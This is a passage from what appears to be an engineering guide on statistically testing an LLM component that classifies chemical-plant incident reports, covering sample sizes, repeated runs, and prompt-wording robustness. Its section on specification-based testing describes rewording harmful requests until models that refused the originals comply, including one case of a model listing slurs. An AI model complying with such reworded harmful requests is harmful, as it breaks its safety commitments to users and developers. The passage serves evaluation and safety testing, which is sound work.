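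Hidden dependencies on a system's environment cause similar trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The model may also have seen published accident reports in training. It could then respond correctly to a famous chlorine leak because it has learned how it ended, and still fail on a new one. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that evaluates models on datasets their developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST said withholding the data reduces the risk that test data ends up in training data and inflates the results.

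The plant's private archive is a safer source of test reports, unless someone has already sent it to a provider that trains on customer data. But if the engineers rewrite the component's instructions until it passes a set of reports, those reports no longer show how it handles new ones. The engineers need one set for development and another for testing that nobody working on the instructions has read.

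### How many items a clean pass requires

If the component fails on a share p of serious reports, it passes a randomly chosen one with probability 1 − p. It passes n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineers want a test that a component at the limit would rarely pass by luck, and the usual meaning of "rarely" is at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

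n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 items with no failures. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 items and a limit of 0.01% needs 29,956. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It means that a component with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a component that has passed has a failure rate below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

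IEC 61508 also sets bands for the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. The table shows how many test items without a failure would be needed to show, at 95% confidence, that this probability is below each band's upper limit and below its lower limit.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Items to enter the band | Items for the strict end |
|---|---|---|---|
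| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 | 299 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 | 299,572 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table, which uses the strict end of each band and rounds the number of tests to 300, 3,000 and so on. Reaching 99% confidence requires about 50% more items. The plant's 1% limit lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but 299 clean items would not qualify the component for an integrity level without the required development record. The bands are useful only for judging how demanding the 1% limit is.

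A rule that allows no failures can also reject good components. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail the 299-item test about one time in four. The engineers can allow one failure if they test more items. With 473 items and at most one failure allowed, a component at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time, but one with a 0.1% failure rate passes 92% of the time. The engineers have to choose between these rules before testing. If they plan for 299 items with no failures, see one failure and then extend the test to 473 items, they have given the component two chances to pass.

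If the software is changed after a failed test, the count of failure-free hours or tests starts again. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a program for 10,000 hours without a failure is not the same as running it for 10,000 hours, seeing ten failures and fixing the causes. For the LLM component, even adding a sentence to the instructions restarts the count. The next attempt also needs new test items, because the engineers wrote that sentence to deal with an old one.

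A pass is weaker evidence if it comes after repeated attempts, even when each attempt uses new items. A component that fails on exactly 1% of serious reports has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 items. If the engineers test it ten times, making changes between attempts that don't affect its failure rate, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The test report should therefore list every attempt, including the failed ones.

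### Can testing show very low failure rates?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

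They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

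Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what a person with no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it fails before it has run for as long again. Counting reports instead of hours, 299 clean items would give the plant's component a 6% chance of at least one critical failure in its first year, with its 20 serious reports, and a 50% chance over 15 years.

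Someone who starts with a favourable opinion gets a better answer, but needs grounds for that opinion, such as a supplier's record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and we had no opinion about it before, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Five successful models from the same provider would give the sixth an 86% probability of success. Even this assumes that the sixth resembles the other five, which is doubtful when each new model behaves differently.

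Some engineers reject these calculations at any level of reliability. Daniels and Tudor object to the assumption that a program is equally likely to succeed every time it runs. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. A program that mishandles leap days could run without a failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, while an observer grew more confident every day. DO-178C also gives no guidance on reliability models, because those available when it was written did not produce results that deserved confidence.

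This objection only partly applies to an LLM component. The plant can send every report in a fresh call with no memory of earlier ones, which removes the most obvious kind of counter. But a hosted service can change without the plant's staff knowing, and a new chemical or a new shift's writing habits can change the inputs. The test result is valid only while the service and the inputs stay roughly the same.

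Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that even sympathetic readers wrongly credit them with a fixed limit on how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and the money available for testing, and cheaper computers have changed it. As testing gets cheaper, they argue, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the test oracle can be trusted. They also answer those who want to drop probabilities altogether, arguing that nobody can decide which development practices make failures rarer without some estimate of how rare the failures are.

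Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second. The plant's component receives about 14 reports a day, so it is much closer to the exception. At three seconds per call, testing it on 29,956 items would take 25 hours.

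Running time is therefore not the obstacle at the plant, but Butler and Finelli note that checking whether each answer is correct can take longer than running the program. If an engineer needs two minutes to check each report, 299 reports take about ten hours and 29,956 take about 1,000 hours. The answer key must also be more reliable than the component, because a key with one wrong entry per thousand cannot support a claimed failure rate of 0.01%.

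Some errors take less work to check. Testing the 0.02% limit on unnecessary shutdowns requires 14,978 ordinary reports, or roughly three years of the archive. But the engineers only have to read the reports to which the component responded "shut down the unit", which should be very few.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that safety claims are rarely certain, so expert judgement will continue to play a role whatever the test result.

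The plant can test against a limit of 1%, so the argument about one in a billion is not relevant to it. The plant could also do the computing and checking for a limit of 0.1%, but the test would need 2,995 realistic serious reports, which would take the plant 150 years to accumulate.

### Why repeats are not new items

Running the same report several times adds less evidence than testing new reports, because the results tend to agree. If the component correctly interprets "my eyes are burning near pump 4" on the first run, it will probably do so on the second. Testers may still repeat runs because serious reports are scarce and model calls are cheap. But 300 reports run ten times each are not enough to support a limit of 0.1%, even if all 3,000 results are clean.

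Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per item, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results for one item are. ρ is 0 if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next run on the same item. It is 1 if all runs on an item give the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With ten runs per item and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent tests.

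| ρ | Design effect | Worth of 3,000 runs on 300 items | Failure rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 tests | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 tests | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 tests | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 tests | 0.99% |

Repeating the same items soon adds little. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs on 300 items would give no more information than 600 independent tests.

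Testers estimate ρ by comparing how much results vary between items with how much they vary within each item. If every run is clean, the results don't vary, so testers cannot tell from the data which row of the table applies. For critical failures, the cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1 and count each report once.

Repeats are still worth running, because they measure run-to-run variation. Suppose one component always fails on the same 3 of 300 reports, while another has a 1% chance of failing on any report. Over 3,000 runs, ten per report, both fail about 30 times. The engineers can study the three reports the first component fails on and perhaps correct its instructions. For the second, they could run each new report three times and act on the strongest response, which would make failures much rarer but increase the number of false alarms.

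A single run can easily miss an intermittent failure. If the component fails on a particular report 5% of the time, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 5% with one run, 40% with ten runs and 92% with fifty.

### From the test set to future reports

The difference between items and runs is also central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. The plant needs to know generalized accuracy, because the reports it receives after deployment will differ from the 300 in the test.

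Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain than estimates of benchmark accuracy, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, shows that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Likewise, a plant that compared two models on its own 300 reports could find that one was clearly better on those reports without having good evidence that the same model would do better on the next 300.

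The common way to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty is to average the results and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Running more trials per question narrows the margin for generalized accuracy but can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions.

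Keller and colleagues recommend another method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β + u

where P is the probability of a correct answer to a question, β describes the model's general ability and u describes how easy that question is. The method treats the values of u as random draws from a bell curve, so it can estimate how much questions vary in general and not just in this set. Keller and colleagues tried it on simulated data and on 22 leading models with three common benchmarks. When its assumptions fitted the data, it gave similar estimates to simple averaging but with narrower margins.

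Researchers already use mixed models where results come in clusters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate term for each prompt to account for repeated runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes one for each scientific paper to account for multiple comments about the same paper. In the second study, the evidence for a difference in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was borderline when the researchers compared averages for each paper (p = 0.046), but strong in the mixed model (p < 0.001). They attribute this to the mixed model's greater statistical power. A plant that wanted to rely on this gain in power would have to check the model's additional assumptions.

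The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task consisted of word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more between table problems than between logic problems. At the plant, the same overall score could come from a few reports that the component nearly always gets wrong or from many that it sometimes gets wrong.

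Estimates of difficulty can also reveal faulty questions. In GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that writers assigned to questions was only weakly related to their difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers' labels may be wrong. Either way, the plant's engineers should not assume they can guess which reports will be hard for the component.

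A mixed model is little help in estimating the rate of critical failures. If the test produces none, the estimate depends entirely on the model's assumptions. The zero-failure formula remains the better basis for the critical-failure criterion, and mixed models are better suited to errors common enough to measure.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) investigated what many repeats add to an ordinary safety test. The term "accelerated stress testing" comes from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. For a language model, the stress can be a higher sampling temperature or small changes to the prompt.

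Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. The prompts covered 18 kinds of risk, with five prompts for each. The ordinary test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The deeper test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model judged every output.

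In the ordinary test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the deeper test at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%. At those rates, 100,000 queries would produce about 7,800 failures with GPT-OSS-20B and 19,500 with Gemma. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability.

The number of repeats does not explain this gap, because an average over 100 runs is more precise than an average over three but not systematically lower. If we apply the ordinary test's scoring to the outputs of the deeper test, Gemma scores about 0.88 and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92. So the high scores must have another cause, perhaps a difference in how the outputs were scored. Broadwater (2026) acknowledges in another version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*,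 that the two measures are not directly equivalent. In that version, three runs per prompt were enough to find failures in 14.4% of outputs.

Results for individual prompts give better evidence for repeating tests. In that version, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three runs, and a small group of prompts caused most of the failures. In the 90-prompt study, the share of prompts without any failure was lower after 100 runs than after three for every model, because some prompts that looked safe at first failed occasionally. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, which is a reasonable range for the plant's own tests.

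Broadwater warns that treating runs as independent may make the results look too certain. The error bars in the temperature comparison avoid part of this problem because they come from resampling whole prompts, not single outputs. The comparison also casts doubt on raising the temperature as a way to stress models, since the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, and the other three models changed little.

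Repeating tests is cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing one model on 225 prompts, including judging the outputs, would cost about $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with fifty. But a plant that pays engineers to check difficult outputs would spend far more.

### Fixing the criteria before the results

Broadwater also recalculated the failure rates at temperature zero under three definitions of failure, and the comparison between the two models changed considerably.

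| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful output or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these or incoherent output | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

With a limit of 2%, GPT-OSS-20B would pass under two of the definitions and fail under the third. A team that chose its definition after seeing the results could justify either decision, perhaps without realising it was doing so. At the plant, even incoherent output could be a critical failure, because the surrounding software might treat an unreadable reply as "no action".

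The engineers should therefore write down the definition together with the number of items and the limit. For serious reports, the plant's criterion could read as follows:

- The test uses 473 serious reports that nobody working on the instructions has seen, and runs each one ten times on a named model version with fixed instructions and settings.
- A report counts as failed if any of its ten runs produces too mild a response, an unreadable reply or no reply within 30 seconds.
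- The component passes if no more than one report fails.
- Any change to the model, instructions or settings cancels the result, and the next attempt needs new reports.

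## Testing changes in the wording and format of prompts

The criterion for serious reports covers only one wording of each report. In use, the component could receive news of the same chlorine leak as a careful paragraph, six misspelt words from a phone, or the opening of an email with a long signature. These differences should not change the response, and the engineers have to check whether they do.

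In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing a prompt's capitalization, spacing or separators could greatly affect a model's accuracy. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found in *State of What Art?* that results differed significantly between paraphrases of the same instruction, and called for evaluations that use many prompts instead of one.

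### Choosing the changes

The plant's engineers write the fixed instructions in the prompt, so they can try several wordings during development, keep the best one and freeze it, but they can't freeze the wording of the reports. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question typically influences a model's token scores more than the question does, so freezing the instructions probably removes a large source of variation.

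The release tests then only need to vary the incoming text. Experiments in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) similarly added typos to the text of test questions but left the system prompt and answer-format markers unchanged. The order of the five responses is also part of the fixed instructions, but it needs separate tests.

| Kind of change | Where it comes from at the plant | Example |
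|---|---|---|
| Typos | Staff typing on phones | "chlorne smell by pmp 4" |
| Spacing | Text copied from another program | Line breaks in the middle of sentences |
| Padding | The export from the reporting form | Quotation marks around the whole report |
| Added context | Email software, polite colleagues | A signature and a legal disclaimer |
| Paraphrase | Different people describing one event | "By pump 4 it smells strongly of chlorine" |
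| Format | A new version of the form | "Location: pump 4. Problem: chlorine smell" |
| Language | Staff whose first language is Polish | The same report in Polish |

The archive shows which of these changes occur and how often. The engineers should also look at the software that passes reports on, because a change there can affect every later report, while a typo affects only one. For example, an update to the reporting form might start putting quotation marks around the text of all reports, including the serious ones.

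Testers can generate variants automatically. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free IBM library that offers 68 changes and applies them one at a time, so testers know which change caused a different response. Except for rewrites by a language model, the same settings always produce the same variant, so another team can repeat the test. The catalogue marks the changes that a real user could produce and separates them from hidden instructions, which belong to security testing. For paraphrases, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a language model to substitute natural-sounding synonyms and also varied the syntax, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones.

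### Checking that the right answer stays the same

A prompt variant is a version of a test item whose wording or format differs but whose correct answer does not. Comparing the responses to the two versions is a form of metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. For a synonym or a minor typo, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the expected relation as

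P(f(x)) = P(x)

where x is the original input, f(x) is the changed input and P gives the model's output. The test needs no answer key, because the two responses only have to match. For the same reason, it cannot detect a component that gives the same wrong response twice.

CheckList, an older framework, calls this an invariance test. It also includes a directional test, in which the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "and two people are coughing" to a report about a smell must never make the plant's component choose a milder response.

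Testers can easily specify the wrong relation. Racharak and colleagues' formula for negation requires the opposite answer. Their example changes a question about whether it would be "common" to find a penguin in Miami to one about whether it would be "not uncommon". But something that is not uncommon is fairly common, so a good model should give the same answer to both questions.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, accepts a variant if the expected answer stays the same and the text still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 variants of the four riskiest kinds (typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words) and rejected only five. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases. The rare failures involved logical expressions, relations between quantities, mathematical notation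 or scientific constants. For instance, splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question.

Incident reports contain many details whose meaning changes with a small edit. Deleting "not" from "valve 3 is not closing" reverses the meaning, and adding a zero turns 15 parts per million into 150.

Tran had a Llama model judge whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same thing. It accepted all the changes to formatting and padding but only 74% of the changes to words. That is much lower than the rate in *Brittlebench*, partly because a text can shift slightly in meaning and still have the same correct answer. An automated judge can also be too lenient. This one accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The plant's engineers should ask only whether the right response is still the same, and should themselves read the variants of serious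 reports.

### Testing a written claim

Even a good check on a sample of variants is weak evidence about the variants that appear to cause failures. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found this in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* when they tested developers' claims about their models. Their method, LEST, starts from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe each model's behaviour and test results.

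The researchers identified 56 claims about self-harm, violence and fairness. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by sending prompts, since most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that nobody outside the company can repeat. If a model refused a harmful request in one wording but complied in another, that would be evidence against 11 of the 29 claims. SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, contained suitable prompts for testing nine of those 11.

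A program then generated variants of 97 of these prompts by replacing words with synonyms, inserting or deleting adjectives and adverbs, switching between the first and third person, paraphrasing whole requests, or replacing one identity group with another. It discarded variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, almost identical to the original or too different from it in meaning. The researchers ran the remaining 1,836 on both models.

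Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. By majority vote, three automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19. In most of the others, either the variant no longer asked for the same harmful thing or the model had not really complied. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims.

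In a sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the original intent, but only 28% of the 312 apparent failures did. A variant that changes the meaning is more likely to change the response, so invalid variants are overrepresented among the apparent failures. Suppose 20 of the plant's 1,000 variants accidentally change which response is right, and the component correctly gives a different response to all 20, which the test counts as failures. If 1% of the other 980 variants cause genuine failures, that adds about ten, so two thirds of the apparent failures are false even though 98% of the variants are valid.

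Some of the confirmed cases are also debatable. One claim was that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to answer questions in a bias benchmark, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The counterexample is a list of slurs that the model produced in response to a variant about which slurs "will be used against" Asian Americans. The model was inconsistent, since it had refused a similar request about Black people. But the claim concerned one benchmark, and a reader could take the variant as a request for a warning. The researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal could test.

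The method suits the plant well because the engineers write the claims. Their instructions might require "isolate the area" or a stronger response to any report that suggests toxic gas in the air. The engineers can list the reports that test this claim, state which responses would contradict it, and vary the reports. Moshood and colleagues mark a claim without suitable prompts as "not covered" and a claim without confirmed failures as "no counterexample observed", but never mark a claim as verified.

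### Measuring instability

Testers usually summarise the results as mean accuracy, which can hide most of the changes in answers because a prompt change that makes some answers wrong often corrects others. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words left accuracy almost the same on every model, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

The test report should therefore include three more figures. The worst case is the accuracy under the most damaging change, and the range is the difference between the best and worst results. The flip rate is the share of test items on which the output changes when only irrelevant details of the prompt have changed.

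Romanou and colleagues also separate difficult items from unstable ones. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of all the scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance, across items, of each item's average score over its wordings. V_prompt is the variance across the wordings of each item, averaged over the items. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the sum of V_item and V_prompt.

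For example, suppose three components each receive four reports in four wordings, and each gets 12 of the 16 right.

| Component | Right answers per report, out of 4 | V_item | V_prompt | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 67% |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.1875 | 100% |

Component B's results on the first two reports don't vary across wordings. It is right half the time on each of the other two, which gives each a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance over the four reports is 0.125, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds. For component A, the engineers have one report to study, but for component C they would do better to make the incoming text more uniform.

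The brittleness score is a poor pass criterion because it is a proportion. A fourth component that got 15 of the 16 right would have a score of 80%, higher than A or B, even though it would be by far the best of the four. Unlike the flip rate, the score also doesn't count changes from one wrong response to another. If a chlorine report produces "send a technician" with one wording and "no action" with another, both count as 0, but the second is more dangerous.

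### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the Llama and Qwen families. Six of their eight benchmarks are multiple choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. In the other two, the model writes code (HumanEval) or solves mathematical word problems (GSM8K).

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each commercial model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks. On the unchanged questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

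| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words (typos, spacing, deleted, merged or split words) | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding (quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends) | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context (a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Average of the four | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Some open-weight models did much worse. Putting quotation marks around the question cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. This matches the largest drop given in the abstract, about 21%. Tran quotes a maximum drop of 12% for the same study, presumably from an earlier version.

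A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, a figure that does not cover GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Padding with quotation marks or new lines changed the ranking most, while spaces around punctuation hardly affected it. If the plant's software adds quotation marks, the engineers should include them when they compare candidate models.

Combining two changes usually lowered scores more than making one, with drops of up to about 45% for one Qwen model on MMLU. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In the coding tasks, models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even though the logic was intact. A plant component that copied stray quotation marks into its reply could fail similarly if the surrounding software no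 longer recognised the response.

The study ran each model only once per condition, so V_prompt includes run-to-run variation, and Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, even when the only difference was spaces around punctuation. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 points under that change. A second run of the unchanged questions would have helped to show how much of GPT-5's loss came from the wording.

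The table also reports the worst change in each group. The word group contains six changes and the other groups contain three each, so the word group is more likely to show a large figure by chance. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluation pipelines use to save computing time but that probably understates what the model can do. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

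### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that crude scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, without letting it write an answer. Others searched the model's reply for exact wording. Such a search can miss a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way, and this happens more often with some prompts than with others.

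In one study, researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of the instructions. They scored the answers by older methods and with a model judge, a language model that compared each answer with the key. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, carefully written scoring rules gave results about as stable as the judge's.

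This is strong evidence about averages, but individual answers were less stable in the study's human check. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Correctness depended on the wording for the other 27%, and for 48% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues consider this a high level of agreement, and it may well be enough for ranking models. It would not be enough at the plant if the response to one in four serious reports depended on how the engineers had phrased the instructions, although they can at least keep that phrasing fixed.

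*Brittlebench* partly answers the objection. For the multiple-choice questions, the models wrote their answers and a program extracted the chosen letter, yet accuracy still fell. However, the program looked only inside a particular tag, so some of the losses may come from incorrectly formatted answers rather than wrong choices. The objection applies more strongly to Tran's examples of changed answers, because he obtained them by ranking the probabilities of the options.

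The distinction matters less in a deployed system, because a correct answer is useless if the plant's software cannot read it. The engineers should therefore score the component with the code that will read its replies in use, and record unreadable replies separately so they know what to repair.

A model judge can also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers have to measure this sensitivity rather than assume it is absent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared responses to ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions. The preferred response stayed the same for eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and for seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to reliably estimate how often rewording changes a judge's preference, and choosing the better of two responses is probably harder than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues found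 almost the same accuracy with two different judges.

Another explanation for prompt sensitivity is that researchers have used vague prompts. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with ones that state the task and list the possible labels. On MMLU, clear instructions cut the standard deviation across ten prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6 for the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B. On a news classification task, clear instructions often made the results worse. Pecher and colleagues note that Sclar's study used vague prompts. Mizrahi's study used clear prompts and still found large effects, though studies of that kind often made larger changes to the prompts.

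Some variants may also be unrealistic. By default, *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people make. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of typos rose, so a plant whose staff misspell one word in twenty should expect a smaller loss than the table shows. Quotation marks around a whole report look stranger but may be more realistic, because some software adds them. Paraphrases, in contrast, can make the test too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote theirs, may have standardised the language and made the questions easier. A worker's own description of a leak could be much harder to interpret.

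### A criterion for changed decisions

The plant's engineers can reuse the 473 serious reports from the main test, provided nobody has changed the instructions since. They make five variants of each report and run each variant once. Like repeated runs, the variants do not count as new test items. Before the test, the engineers write down three rules:

- For each kind of change, no more than one report may receive too mild a response or an unreadable reply.
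- For each kind of change, the response may differ from the original response on no more than 15 reports.
- An engineer who has not seen the responses checks every pair of texts on which the response changed, mixed with other pairs. Pairs with different right answers do not count as changes.

The first rule sets the same limit as for the original reports, because a software update could apply the same change to every report. The second keeps the advice consistent enough for supervisors to take it seriously. If the true flip rate were 5%, the component would have less than a 5% chance of changing its response on 15 or fewer of the 473 reports.

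Suppose that the component gave the right response to 450 of the original reports (95.1%), and that the later runs produced these results:

| Version of the 473 reports | Right response | Response changed | Too mild or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | 451 (95.3%) | 3 (0.6%) | 0 |
| Typos at the rate found in the archive | 449 (94.9%) | 11 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 450 (95.1%) | 4 (0.8%) | 0 |
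| Quotation marks from the export | 452 (95.6%) | 17 (3.6%) | 3 |
| Email signature and disclaimer | 446 (94.3%) | 14 (3.0%) | 1 |
| Polish translation | 441 (93.2%) | 22 (4.7%) | 1 |

Mean accuracy would not reveal a problem, since the worst version is only about two points below the best. The version with quotation marks has the highest accuracy because it corrected several responses that had been too strong. But it fails both numerical rules and has three critical failures that the average would not show. The Polish version fails the second rule.

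The response changes for 49 reports (10.4%) under at least one of the five edits. To measure run-to-run variation, the engineers run the unedited reports five times in total, and the response differs from the original at least once for nine of them (1.9%). Wording therefore accounts for most of the instability.

Testing five kinds of change also gives a good component more chances to fail. The component with a 0.1% failure rate, which passes the main test 92% of the time, would pass the first rule for all five kinds only about 65% of the time if the results were independent. In practice, the same difficult reports tend to fail under several changes, so the figure should be higher. The engineers should still expect some false alarms, and should limit the test to changes that will occur at the plant.

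A few lines of ordinary code can remove the quotation marks before the report reaches the model, which then receives text it has already passed on. The engineers can specify and test that code by conventional methods. An automatic spelling corrector would be riskier, because it could replace a misspelt chemical name with an ordinary word. For Polish reports, the engineers could add a translation step, which would itself need testing, or send the reports straight to a supervisor who reads Polish.

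## Testing changes in the order of options

The component's instructions list the five responses in order from "no action" to "evacuate". The engineers froze that order with the rest of the prompt, but a different order might have led to different decisions, because the component may have position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. If it favours the first option, this order biases it towards doing nothing.

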